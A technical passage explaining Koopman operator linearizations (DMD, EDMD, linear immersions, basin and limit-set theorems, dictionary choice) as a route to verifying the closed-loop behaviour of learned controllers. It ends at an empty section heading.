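# Koopman linearizations as verifiable abstractions of learned agents and their environments

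## What is a Koopman linearization, and what would make it a verifiable abstraction?

A Koopman linearization describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule. The rule acts on a list of functions of the state rather than directly on the state. These functions might include a coordinate, the square of a coordinate or the output of a neural network. Multiplying the list by a matrix moves it forward by one time step. The mathematician Bernard Osgood Koopman published the idea in 1931. Engineers now apply it to fluids, robots and power grids, usually by fitting the matrix to recorded data.

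The same idea is attractive for trained agents. An agent that steers a vehicle responds to an environment that its own actions are changing, and the combined system is usually nonlinear and hard to prove anything about. Linear systems are much easier to prove things about, so if a linear model could stand in for the agent and its environment, an engineer could check that model instead. Whether the result carries over to the real system depends on how closely the two agree, and most of the difficulty is in establishing that agreement.

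### Closed loops and why they are hard to check

Write x(t) for the state at time step t, a list of numbers such as the position and speed of a car. The agent's policy, π, is the function that picks an action from the state: u(t) = π(x(t)). The environment responds according to a function f, so that x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Putting the policy into the environment's equation gives the closed loop:

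x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = F(x(t))

The single function F now contains both the physics and the neural network. (If the agent has a memory, the contents of the memory become part of x.)

A typical safety question is whether the loop, starting from a given set of states, can enter a bad state, such as a collision, within T steps. Answering it requires some knowledge of the reachable set, which is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that this problem is undecidable when the environment has nonlinear dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The network adds another difficulty. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Even checking one pass through such a network against conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-hard,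 so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case.

Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that must contain the reachable set. If this larger set avoids the bad states, so does the real system. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one widely used tool, describes the usual procedure, which is to bound the states the loop can reach in one step, use the resulting set as the next starting set, and repeat.

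The trouble is that slack builds up. Consider a loop that turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by about one percent:

x₁(t+1) = 0.7 (x₁(t) − x₂(t)), x₂(t+1) = 0.7 (x₁(t) + x₂(t))

Suppose both coordinates start between −1 and 1. A tool that stores only a separate range for each coordinate must allow for x₁ being at its maximum while x₂ is at its minimum, so its ranges grow by a factor of 1.4 at every step. After ten steps they run from about −29 to 29, although neither coordinate can actually exceed 0.91 in absolute value.

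*Closing the Loop* (2026) uses "concrete reachability" for analysis that discards the correlations between coordinates and between time steps in this way. "Symbolic reachability" keeps them by carrying linear bounds from the starting state through every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) achieves a similar effect by encoding two or more steps as one optimization problem, which grows with every step it covers. These methods help, but results still vary a good deal between tools. On one benchmark in *Closing the Loop*, which involves controlling the orientation of a rigid body, one tool certified the property in 2.4 seconds and another in 20, while a third was inconclusive and others did not support the problem.

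The rotating loop above is linear, which allows a much better method. If x(t+1) = A x(t) for a fixed matrix A, then the state after ten steps is A¹⁰ x(0). A¹⁰ maps the starting set directly to the final one, so there are no intermediate sets in which slack could build up. Applying it to the starting square gives the exact largest coordinate, which is about 0.904.

This works for more complicated sets too. Tools often store a set of states as a zonotope, which is a center point plus a sum of fixed direction vectors, each scaled by any number between −1 and 1. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (Naderi, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a matrix turns one zonotope into another exactly, by multiplying the center and the direction vectors. Adding two zonotopes, for example to account for bounded noise, is also exact. A question about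 a linear system over a fixed number of steps therefore reduces to routine arithmetic.

### Observables and the Koopman operator

Koopman's construction makes a nonlinear system linear by changing what the equation describes. An observable is any function g that assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator, written K, takes an observable and returns its value one step later, as a function of the current state:

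(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

If g maps a car's present state to its speed, then Kg maps that same state to the speed the car will have at the next step. For a random environment, the usual definition replaces the next value with its expected value.

The operator is linear whatever F looks like. Take two observables g and h and two numbers a and b. Then

K(ag + bh)(x) = (ag + bh)(F(x)) = a g(F(x)) + b h(F(x)) = a (Kg)(x) + b (Kh)(x)

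The proof uses only the definition of adding two functions. It makes no assumption about F, so F can contain a neural network with billions of parameters. The operator is linear in the observable g, which does not imply that doubling the state doubles the next state.

The observables of a system form an infinite-dimensional space, so in general K is not a matrix that a computer can store. In *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms*, Colbrook (2023) describes Koopman linearization as exchanging a finite-dimensional nonlinear system for an infinite-dimensional linear one. Practical work depends on finding a finite list of observables that captures enough of the operator.

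For decades the operator was mainly a tool of pure mathematics. Koopman introduced it for Hamiltonian systems (the frictionless systems of classical mechanics), and it was used in the proofs of the ergodic theorems of the early 1930s, which relate averages over time to averages over space. Colbrook traces the modern computational work to two sources. Igor Mezić showed in 2005 how to decompose observables into components that each evolve in a simple way, and Peter Schmid separately developed dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), an algorithm for extracting patterns from fluid flow data. Clarence Rowley and co-authors connected the two in 2009. *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (2014), by Matthew Williams, Ioannis Kevrekidis and Rowley, then generalized DMD to nonlinear observables as extended DMD (EDMD).

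### An example that works exactly

For some systems a short list of observables is enough. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, studied a family of such systems, and Naderi and colleagues use a close relative as their introductory example. With numbers filled in, it reads:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5 (x₂(t) − x₁(t)²)

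The square in the second equation makes the system nonlinear. Now choose three observables: y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁². The map from a state to the vector of its observables is the lifting. The next value of y₁ is 0.9 y₁, and the next value of y₂ is 0.5 y₂ − 0.5 y₃. That leaves y₃, whose next value is (0.9 x₁)² = 0.81 x₁² = 0.81 y₃. All three next values are linear combinations of the same three observables, so the entire system fits in one matrix:

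```
[ y1(t+1) ]   [ 0.9   0     0    ] [ y1(t) ]
[ y2(t+1) ] = [ 0     0.5  -0.5  ] [ y2(t) ]
[ y3(t+1) ]   [ 0     0     0.81 ] [ y3(t) ]
```

Starting from the state (1, 2), the two forms give the same results:

| Step | Nonlinear rule (x₁, x₂) | Linear rule (y₁, y₂, y₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5, 0.81) |
| 2 | (0.81, −0.155) | (0.81, −0.155, 0.6561) |

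The first two entries give back the original state. The linear rule is exact for every starting state and any number of steps, whereas a tangent approximation is accurate only near one point. The example works because the next value of each observable is a linear combination of the same three observables. Observables with this property span what is called an invariant subspace.

The linear form also makes long-range questions easy to answer without step-by-step simulation. To four decimal places, the tenth power of the matrix gives x₂(10) = 0.0010 x₂(0) − 0.1945 x₁(0)². If x₁ starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 1.9 and 2.1, then x₂ must lie between −0.234 and −0.155 after ten steps.

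Lifting complicates verification because real states always satisfy y₃ = y₁², so after lifting they lie on a curved surface. Zonotopes and boxes have flat sides, so a box around a piece of the surface also contains points that correspond to no real state. For a similar system, Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, plotted a linear trajectory that started off the surface and matched no trajectory of the real system. Such extra trajectories can cause false alarms, but they cannot make an unsafe system look safe, since the box still contains all the real ones.

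### Fitting the matrix to data

In the example, we can read the matrix off the equations. For a trained agent, the function F is either unknown or far too complicated to do this, so researchers estimate the matrix from recorded behavior. The data are snapshot pairs, each made up of a state and the state that followed it.

Plain DMD places the earlier states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the later states as the columns of a matrix Y. It then looks for the matrix A that makes AX as close as possible to Y, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. The solution is

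A = Y X†

where X† is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the ordinary inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. EDMD adds one step beforehand. The user picks a dictionary, which is a finite list of observables ψ₁, …, ψₙ, and evaluates all of them on every snapshot. Calling the resulting matrices Ψ_X and Ψ_Y, the formula becomes

A = Ψ_Y Ψ_X†

If the dictionary contains only the state coordinates, EDMD reduces to DMD. The lifted model consists of the fitted matrix and a rule for recovering the state.

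The example above shows how DMD and EDMD differ. Suppose the data contain two snapshots, starting at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). DMD can fit both perfectly with the rule that x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value and x₂ to a quarter. For a third snapshot starting at (2, 2), this rule predicts a next x₂ of 0.5, but the correct value is −1. No two-by-two matrix can fit all three snapshots, because the next x₂ also depends on x₁². EDMD with the dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²) recovers the exact three-by-three matrix from the same three snapshots.

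With most dictionaries, the lifted model is not exact. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) expresses the next value of each observable as a combination of the dictionary's observables plus a residual, the part that the lifted model misses. EDMD makes the residuals small on average over the recorded snapshots, but it does not by itself limit them anywhere else. When there are more observables than snapshots, many matrices fit the data equally well, and the formula returns the one with the smallest entries overall. This convention is sensible, but it has no particular connection to how the system behaves between the data points.

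### When the list of observables does not close

A small change is enough to break the exact example. Add a quadratic term to the first equation:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + 0.1 x₁(t)²

The next value of x₁ is still a combination of observables on the list. The next value of x₁² is not:

(0.9 x₁ + 0.1 x₁²)² = 0.81 x₁² + 0.18 x₁³ + 0.01 x₁⁴

Adding x₁³ and x₁⁴ to the list doesn't close it, because the next value of x₁⁴ contains x₁⁸, the next value of x₁⁸ contains x₁¹⁶, and so on without end. Brunton and colleagues concluded that finite lists which close and also contain the state itself are quite rare.

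The simplest fix is to drop the terms that do not fit. That leaves a three-by-three matrix much like the earlier one, except that the first row is now (0.9, 0, 0.1). Starting from (1, 2), the linear model still gets both coordinates right at the first step. At the second step it gives x₁ = 0.981 and x₂ = −0.155, while the real values are 1 and −0.25. After that, the two drift apart permanently. In the real system, x₁ stays at 1 forever, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. In the linear model, x₁ decays toward zero and has fallen to 0.24 by step 20. A least-squares fit would choose somewhat different coefficients, depending on the data, but it would also have to leave something out.

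### What to do with the agent's actions

Koopman's definition applies to a system that runs by itself. An agent's actions complicate matters, and there are three common ways to handle them.

One option is to fold the policy into the dynamics, as in the closed-loop equation above. The actions then disappear from the model, and the definition applies without changes. This is the natural choice if the question is how one particular trained agent behaves in one particular environment. But the model describes only that pairing, so the matrix is out of date after further training or if a human operator takes over. The model also cannot separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. And because F now includes the neural network, the dictionary must handle the network's nonlinearity as well as that of the physics.

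A second option keeps the actions visible and adds a linear term for them. With z for the vector of observables, the model is

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

Joshua Proctor and co-authors introduced this form as DMD with control in 2016, and the same least-squares approach yields A and B together. An engineer can use one such model to study many policies, or can ask what would happen under any sequence of actions within some range. What the model loses is any interaction between action and state: a given push always has the same effect on the observables. In the exact example, this is harmless if the action enters the second equation. If it enters the first, the next value of x₁² becomes

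(0.9 x₁ + u)² = 0.81 x₁² + 1.8 x₁u + u²

and the term x₁u has no place in the model. A bigger dictionary will not always help. Shang and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that a linear action term can be exact only when the actions never influence the nonlinear part of the system. For systems without that structure, they showed that no model of this form becomes arbitrarily accurate, however many observables it has.

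Verifying a specific agent raises a further problem. Substituting its policy into the linear model sets u to a neural network's output, which makes the loop nonlinear again. The alternative is to let u range over every action the agent could take, which keeps the analysis linear but includes many action sequences the agent would never choose.

The third option is a bilinear model, which adds products of actions and observables:

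z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + u₁(t) N₁ z(t) + … + uₘ(t) Nₘ z(t)

Here the effect of an action can depend on the state, so the model can represent the term x₁u above. It still can't represent u² unless the modeler treats u² as an additional action. But the model is linear only when the actions are known in advance. When both the action and the state are uncertain, their product no longer maps zonotopes to zonotopes, so a tool must again over-approximate at every step.

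Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, compared these forms on two simulated systems. The first was an externally driven Duffing oscillator, a standard test case with resting points at −1 and 1. Over ten test runs of 150 steps, the median error was 1.06 for the linear-action model and 0.52 for the bilinear one. An error of 1.06 is about the distance from the midpoint to a resting point, so the linear-action model was of little use over that many steps. The second system was an electric motor in which the effect of the action rises and falls as the action grows. The bilinear term made almost no difference (0.272 against 0.276) because both models assume that the effect is proportional to the action. Models with a richer set of functions of the action reduced the error to about 0.01.

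### Faithful and checkable

To be useful for verification, a lifted model needs two properties that are easy to confuse.

A model is faithful if the gap between its predictions and the real system has a known bound that holds for all the starting states and time steps that matter. A low average error on test data is encouraging but does not meet this standard. A model is checkable for a given property if a computation can decide in a reasonable time whether the model has that property.

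The truncated model from the quadratic example is checkable, but for some starting states it is not faithful at all. A short calculation proves that if the model's x₁ starts at 1, it is below 0.25 by step 20. The proof is correct for the model, but its conclusion is false for the real system, where x₁ stays at 1. If 0.25 were the safe distance from a wall, the proof would mislead us about whether the system was safe.

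Faithfulness also depends on where the system starts. If x₁ instead begins between −0.1 and 0.1, the dropped terms, 0.18 x₁³ + 0.01 x₁⁴, are never larger than 0.0002. Because the system contracts, the errors do not accumulate, and the same matrix predicts both coordinates to within 0.001 at every future step.

A model can be faithful without being checkable. The simplest example is the closed loop itself, which models its own behavior with zero error, but checking it is the undecidable problem that motivated the search for a simpler model. The full Koopman operator is also faithful but not checkable. In the quadratic example, x₂ and all the powers of x₁ describe the system perfectly, but that list is infinitely long.

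Verification needs both properties, and a safety margin is the usual way to combine them. In the exact example, x₂ was at most −0.155 after ten steps. Suppose the same figure came from an approximate model, and the requirement is that x₂ be negative. If the model's error at step ten is at most 0.1, the real x₂ is at most −0.055 and the requirement holds. If the error could be as large as 0.2, the calculation on the model is still valid, but it doesn't show that the real system meets the requirement.

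Verification needs an abstraction, which is a simpler model whose possible behaviors include every behavior of the real system that matters for the property. A fitted matrix rarely qualifies by itself, because it predicts exactly one future for each starting state, and that prediction is usually slightly wrong. It becomes an abstraction once the analyst widens each prediction by a proven error bound, so that the real trajectory is certain to lie inside. Naderi and colleagues criticize an earlier Koopman method for skipping this step, which left its guarantees covering only the learned model. Their own method estimates a set of possible residuals from the data and adds it to the reachable set. To extend that estimate to states between the recorded ones, they must assume that the real dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the current state changes the next state by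 at most a fixed multiple of that amount.

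## When can a nonlinear system be written exactly as a finite linear one?

A finite list of observables gives an exact linear model only if the list closes, and in the quadratic example above it never did. Mathematicians now have a good understanding of when a better list exists, which depends mostly on where the system's trajectories end up.

Most of the theory is in continuous time, where x′ is the rate at which the state x changes. A linear model has the form z′ = Az, with the solution z(t) = e^(At) z(0), where e^(At) is the matrix exponential. Recording the state at regular intervals τ gives the step-by-step form again, with e^(Aτ) as the matrix.

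A smooth system can be written exactly as a finite linear one, with the state itself among the observables, if the state's successive time derivatives (x′, x″ and so on) are all linear combinations of a fixed, finite set of functions of the state. Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023), in *Linearizability of Flows by Embeddings*, credit this test to a 1983 paper by Claude, Fliess and Isidori. The equation x′ = x − x³ fails it, like the quadratic example, because each further derivative brings in a higher power of x.

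A system that fails this test may still have an exact finite linear form, because the observables don't have to include the state. We only need to be able to compute the state from them, using a nonlinear formula if necessary.

### Immersions and limit sets

A linear immersion is a map F from states to vectors that carries every trajectory of the system to a trajectory of some linear system:

F(x(t)) = e^(At) F(x(0)) for every starting state and every t ≥ 0

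An immersion is a lifting with no residual. A constant F meets the definition for any system but is useless because it gives every state the same vector. We want a one-to-one immersion, so that the vector determines the state.

The ω-limit set of a trajectory is the set of points that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to as time goes on. If the trajectory settles at a resting point (an equilibrium), the limit set is that point. If it settles into a repeating orbit (a limit cycle), the limit set is the whole orbit.

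*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) proves that having multiple limit sets can make a one-to-one immersion impossible. The theorem applies to a region in which a continuous path joins any two states and every trajectory is precompact, meaning that it stays bounded and does not approach a point missing from the region. The region must also have more than one limit set, but only countably many (few enough to number 1, 2, 3 and so on). Under these conditions, every continuous linear immersion sends all the limit sets to the same set.

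The equation x′ = x − x³ shows why. It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Positive states move to 1, negative states move to −1, and 0 stays put. Let F be any continuous linear immersion, and start from a small positive x. In the lifted space, the trajectory begins at F(x), which is close to F(0), and ends at F(1). Meanwhile F(0) does not move. In a linear system, two bounded trajectories can only drift apart by a limited factor: there is a number M such that the gap never exceeds M times its initial size. Therefore

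|F(1) − F(0)| ≤ M |F(x) − F(0)|

As x approaches 0, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, while the left-hand side does not depend on x. So F(1) = F(0), and the same argument from the other side gives F(−1) = F(0).

F must also map the states between the equilibria to that same point, so it is constant on the whole interval from −1 to 1. A trajectory between 0 and 1 approaches 0 in backward time and 1 in forward time, so its lifted version would have to leave a resting point and then return to it. Linear systems have no such trajectories, because anything that dies out in forward time grows in backward time.

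The same reasoning works in discrete time, with powers of a matrix in place of e^(At). The quadratic example has resting points at 0 and 1, so every exact continuous lifting of it is constant between them, and a different list of functions would not have helped.

Liu and colleagues base their general proof on a property they call closed basins. The basin of a limit set consists of the starting states that lead to it, and it is closed if it includes its own boundary. In the example, the basin of 1 is x > 0, which leaves out its boundary point 0. In a linear system, every basin is closed because of the limit on how far trajectories can drift apart. If F kept some limit sets apart, these closed basins would divide the image of a connected region into countably many separate closed pieces. Wacław Sierpiński proved in 1918 that such a division can have only one piece. His result requires the number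 of pieces to be countable, since an interval can be divided into uncountably many closed pieces, its individual points.

### A claim and its counterexamples

Before this theorem, the literature contained several conflicting claims. Brunton and colleagues stated that no system with multiple fixed points has a finite linear model containing the state, reasoning that a finite linear system has a single fixed point. This premise fails when A has a zero eigenvalue, because z′ = Az then has a whole line or plane of fixed points. The set of lifted states might meet that line or plane at only a few points, one for each equilibrium.

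Discontinuous observables make it easy to write a nonlinear system exactly as a finite linear one. Liu and colleagues credit the earliest such example to a 2019 paper by Craig Bakker and co-authors, who gave a one-to-one immersion for a one-dimensional system with three equilibria. We can build one for x′ = x − x³ with two observables, y = 1/x² − 1 and s = the sign of x, setting both to zero at x = 0. Then y′ = −2y and s′ = 0, which is linear. The three equilibria map to different points on the line y = 0, all fixed points of the linear system. This example drops the assumption that F, the map from x to (y, s), is continuous.

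Bakker, Ramachandran and Rosenthal (2020), in *Learning Bounded Koopman Observables*, then argued that any observable that stays constant along trajectories and takes different values at two isolated fixed points must be discontinuous. Their proof assumes that every state lies in the basin of attraction of some fixed point.

A smooth counterexample gets around that. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, began with a linear system in three dimensions:

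x′ = y, y′ = x, z′ = 0

One example starts with a linear system in three dimensions whose fixed points fill the vertical axis. Inside this space, a smooth surface consists of two horizontal sheets at heights 0 and 1, with a quadrant cut out of each and a curved piece joining them through the gap. The surface is made up of complete trajectories and meets the vertical axis only twice, so flattening it gives a plane with two isolated equilibria. The three original coordinates are smooth observables that describe the motion on this plane exactly. In suitable coordinates for the plane, a larger lifting into 20 dimensions also contains the state. The example drops the assumption of precompactness, since some trajectories go to infinity.

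Kvalheim and Arathoon give a simpler example, a sphere that rotates steadily about its axis. The poles are its only equilibria, and the motion is already linear because it is a rotation of three-dimensional space. Each circle of latitude is a separate limit set, so there are uncountably many, and the theorem's countability assumption fails.

No equilibrium in either of these smooth examples attracts the states around it. This matters because Kvalheim and Arathoon proved that if a bounded attractor attracts some but not all of a connected state space, no continuous one-to-one linear immersion of the whole space exists. The result requires no assumption about the other trajectories, so it holds even if there are runaway trajectories or a continuum of limit sets elsewhere.

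### Systems that do linearize

Exact models are much easier to find in a region with only one limit set. For example, when x > 0, the observable y = 1/x² − 1 is one-to-one and turns x′ = x − x³ into y′ = −2y.

Liu and colleagues give a two-dimensional relative of this example:

x₁′ = x₁ − x₂ − x₁(x₁² + x₂²)
x₂′ = x₁ + x₂ − x₂(x₁² + x₂²)

Every trajectory except the one resting at the origin spirals toward the unit circle, which is a limit cycle. No linear system has an isolated limit cycle, so one might expect linearization to fail. But write r for the distance from the origin and take the observables

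u = x₁/r, v = x₂/r, w = 1/r² − 1

These obey u′ = −v, v′ = u and w′ = −2w. The pair (u, v) gives the angle and rotates at a constant speed, while w measures the distance from the circle and decays. The map is one-to-one and continuous everywhere except at the origin, where it diverges. The plane without the origin is still connected, and the circle is its only limit set.

Some limit cycles have no continuous one-to-one immersion into a finite-dimensional linear system. In an example from Kvalheim and Arathoon, r′ = −(r − 1)³ and the angle turns at speed r. Trajectories approach the circle so slowly that their angle keeps drifting relative to any point moving around it, which rules out such an immersion. More generally, Kvalheim and Arathoon showed that if such an immersion exists, the motion on the attractor must consist of steady rotations, which excludes chaotic attractors.

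An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if nearby states stay nearby and converge to it. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) proved in *Global Linearization Without Hyperbolicity* that the entire basin of such an equilibrium has a continuous one-to-one linear immersion with only as many observables as the state has coordinates, provided that trajectories exist for all past and future times. Unlike older theorems, theirs does not require nearby states to approach the equilibrium at an exponential rate.

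Their proof surrounds the equilibrium with a closed surface that each trajectory crosses exactly once. It then describes each state by where its trajectory crosses the surface and how long before or after the crossing the trajectory reaches that state. This shows that the observables exist, but computing them this way requires already knowing the trajectories.

The observables can also be useless in practice. For x′ = −x³, which approaches 0 more slowly than any exponential, the function

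h(x) = sign(x) e^(−1/(2x²)), with h(0) = 0

satisfies h′ = −h exactly. At x = 0.2 its value is about 0.000004, and at x = 0.1 it is about 2 × 10⁻²². Even a tiny error in h would make it impossible to tell these two states apart.

### What happens when the immersion is learned

For a trained agent, a program has to learn F and A from snapshot pairs. The learned F satisfies the immersion equation only at the recorded states, so the theorem may not rule it out. Liu and colleagues considered any continuous F that separates two limit sets of a system meeting the theorem's conditions. They showed that if the snapshots gradually fill the region, then for every sufficiently short sampling interval there is a number of snapshots beyond which no matrix A lets F fit the data perfectly.

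This result concerns perfect fits, and the number of snapshots depends on F. A flexible network can fit a given finite data set exactly and still separate success from failure. With some error allowed, a model can separate them however much data there is.

Training methods usually discourage collapse as well. A Koopman autoencoder learns the lifting and the readout together as neural networks, and its loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the state. A collapsed lifting reconstructs the state badly, so training tends to produce a lifting that does not collapse but has some error in its linear predictions.

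### An agent that can succeed or fail

Suppose x′ = x − x³ crudely describes an agent in its environment, where 1 is success, −1 is failure and 0 is the tipping point between them. We want to prove that a given set of starting states leads to success. An exact linear model with finitely many continuous observables assigns success and failure the same vector, so we can't use it to prove this.

Real episodes do not always meet the conditions of Liu and colleagues' theorem. For example, the theorem does not apply if a simulator freezes a robot wherever it falls, because the possible final states then form a continuum. The result on attractors may still apply if success is attracting and the agent sometimes fails. Both results assume that trajectories depend continuously on the starting state, which may not hold if the policy switches abruptly between actions.

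One option is to fit a separate model in each basin, as Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley recommended. This works very well on the success side of our example. If x starts between 0.1 and 2, y = 1/x² − 1 starts between −0.75 and 99. After five time units, y has shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which puts x within 0.003 of success at x = 1.

But the model holds only for states in the success basin, and identifying those states is most of the safety question. The observable also grows without bound near the boundary, reaching 9,999 at x = 0.01. Kvalheim and Arathoon proved that every continuous one-to-one linear immersion of an attractor's basin goes to infinity in this way. A set of starting states that extends to the boundary, where a proof would be most useful, therefore has an unbounded image.

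*On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studies how to continue observables across these singularities. It uses eigenfunctions, which are observables that grow or decay at a single fixed rate. In our example, y = 1/x² − 1 is an eigenfunction that fails at 0, and x/√(1 − x²) is one that fails at −1 and 1. Raising the second to the power −2 gives the first, so either formula can be used where the other fails, although the singularities remain.

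Another option is to let training find the basins. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) describes an encoder that sets most of its outputs to zero, so the pattern of nonzero outputs can label the local dynamics. The researchers tested it on 15 artificial two-dimensional systems without giving it the basin locations. For states well inside a basin, the patterns largely matched the true basins, whereas an ordinary dense encoder put all states into one group. This result is little evidence about states near a boundary. Long forecasts also improved, but they relied on periodically decoding the predicted state and encoding it again. Each re-encoding applies a neural network, so an analyst can no longer represent the whole forecast with one power of a matrix.

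Discontinuous observables avoid the collapse. In *On the lifting and reconstruction of nonlinear systems with multiple invariant sets*, Pan and Duraisamy (2023) multiply each basin's observables by an indicator, a function that equals 1 inside the basin and 0 outside. If each basin has an exact finite model, combining them this way gives a linear model of the whole system that is exact almost everywhere (in practice, everywhere except on the basin boundaries).

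This is nearly circular for verification, because the observables include the indicator of the success basin, and computing it requires answering the question we set out to check. Approximating the indicator does not remove the difficulty. In our example, a continuous approximation of the sign of x that equals −1 at failure and 1 at success cannot be close to −1 just below x = 0 and close to 1 just above it. Some starting states near 0 therefore have a value far from that of the outcome they eventually reach. The linear model predicts that this value never changes, so its final error for those states is large, however sharp the approximation.

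*Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (2026) reports experimental evidence of the same problem. EDMD failed to recover the two basins of a Duffing oscillator with polynomials of degree up to 3, and again with degree up to 6, mainly because polynomials cannot represent a jump. A neural method recovered the rough shape of the basins, though the paper cautions that this is not a certified calculation.

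Indicators cause a further problem if the agent's actions remain explicit in the model. Bakker and colleagues proved that when a model includes an indicator as an observable and its control terms are bounded, no control input can move the model's state from one basin to another. A real agent may be able to do this, for instance by pushing a ball out of one valley into the next.

A better option is to use a finite horizon, since limit sets concern infinite time and a safety check usually covers a fixed number of steps. The region should also leave out the final states, because shortening the horizon is not enough by itself. If trajectories never leave the region and F satisfies the linear rule for one second from every state in it, then F also satisfies the rule for the next second, and so on forever.

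On the open interval between −1 and 1, the observable q = x/√(1 − x²) satisfies q′ = q. It is one-to-one and continuous, including at the tipping point, and its sign shows whether a starting state leads to success or failure. If x starts between 0.1 and 0.5, the linear model implies that x lies between 0.89 and 0.997 after three time units. The collapse theorem does not apply because the trajectories approach −1 or 1, which the open interval excludes. If the episode stops as soon as x reaches 0.95 or −0.95, the model does not need to include those endpoints.

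No one has such a formula for a typical trained agent, and a fitted substitute would need a bound on its error over the whole horizon. Even with an exact formula, starting states near the tipping point would remain difficult to check. From x = 0.000001, the state takes about 14.5 time units to reach 0.9, so a check over ten time units cannot show that it does.

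## Which observables should be used?

Without exact observables for a trained agent, an engineer has to choose a dictionary and accept some error. The dictionary should span a nearly invariant subspace, but this can conflict with the need to make it rich enough to recover the state and express the property we want to check.

Invariance alone does not make a dictionary useful, as the constant immersion showed. A dictionary that contains only ψ(x) = 1 has an exact model, the one-by-one matrix A = 1. This model is very easy to check, but it cannot distinguish a car in its lane from a car in a ditch because ψ has the same value for both.

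Mezić and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a system whose two coordinates lie between −1 and 1:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.4 (sin x₂(t) + x₁(t)²) + 0.01 x₂(t)²

They compared three dictionaries, each containing the one before it. The error in the table is the largest one-step relative error over all combinations of the listed observables.

| Dictionary | Largest relative error | Recovers x₂? |
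|---|---|---|
| 1, x₁, x₁² | 0 | No |
| 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² | 4.8% | Yes |
| 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² | 82.3% | Yes |

The smallest dictionary is exactly invariant because x₁ evolves independently of x₂, but for the same reason it contains no information about x₂. Adding x₂ introduces little error, since the sine is close to a straight line on this range. Adding x₂² does not make the dictionary invariant, even though that term appears in the equations. Its next value is the square of the right-hand side of the x₂ equation, and that square contains terms such as x₁⁴ and x₁² sin x₂ that are not in the dictionary.

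A larger dictionary can therefore be worse, even for a linear system. Shi, Haseli and colleagues (2024) give the example x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) in *Koopman Operators in Robot Learning*. The dictionary containing only x is exact, but adding sin x makes it inexact, because sin(0.5x) is not a linear combination of x and sin x. They also note that without a model of the system, one cannot estimate how many observables a given accuracy requires.

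### The main families

A polynomial dictionary contains all products of the state coordinates up to some degree. It suits verification because many properties become linear in the observables. For example, staying outside a circle of radius 1 means x₁² + x₂² ≥ 1, which is linear if both squares are observables. However, the dictionary grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Two coordinates and degree 10 give 66 polynomials, while twenty coordinates and degree 4 give 10,626.

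Radial basis functions depend only on the distance to a chosen center. A common form is

ψᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / (2ℓ²))

where cᵢ is the center and ℓ sets the width of the bump. Engineers often place the centers by clustering the data. Each function is easy to bound over a box of states, since its extremes occur at the points nearest to and farthest from the center. Far from all the centers, every function is close to zero, so the dictionary can barely tell states apart there.

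Random Fourier features are the functions sin(ω·x) and cos(ω·x), with the frequency vectors ω drawn at random. They are easy to bound over a box, but the quality of the model depends on which frequencies are drawn. The linear model may also predict a value above 1 for a cosine, which no real state can produce.

Mezić and colleagues tested these three families on a Duffing oscillator, using 25 snapshot pairs from a grid of starting states. The polynomials, up to degree 4, had the lowest average one-step error for the state, but their long-term forecasts were poor, probably because the model predicted the higher powers badly and those errors reached the state in later steps. In a second test with 225 pairs, larger Fourier and radial dictionaries reduced the error until it leveled off, while the training error of the polynomials kept growing with their degree. The long-term forecasts in the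 first test, like those of the sparse autoencoder, relied on re-encoding the predicted state, in this case every four steps.

Kernel methods construct the observables from the recorded data. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two states, and the dictionary contains one function k(xᵢ, ·) for each recorded state xᵢ. Ten thousand snapshots give ten thousand observables, unless the engineer compresses the dictionary. The kernel also determines an infinite-dimensional space of functions. For some kernels, including the Wendland and Matérn families, the Koopman operator maps this space into itself when the dynamics are sufficiently smooth. This invariance makes pointwise error bounds possible. The popular squared exponential kernel appears to lack it except when the dynamics are linear.

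Time delays use past measurements as observables, which helps when sensors don't reveal the full state. For example, the observables might be the last five readings of a distance sensor. At the next step, each reading moves one place along the list, and only the newest reading has to be predicted. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (Conradie, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometrically, with every direction in such a dictionary exactly predictable except one. For verification, the starting set must then be a set of histories. If we let each of the five readings lie anywhere in its range, we include many sequences that the system could never produce.

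All the smooth families also struggle with dynamics that jump, as when a robot's foot hits the ground.

### Learned observables and their losses

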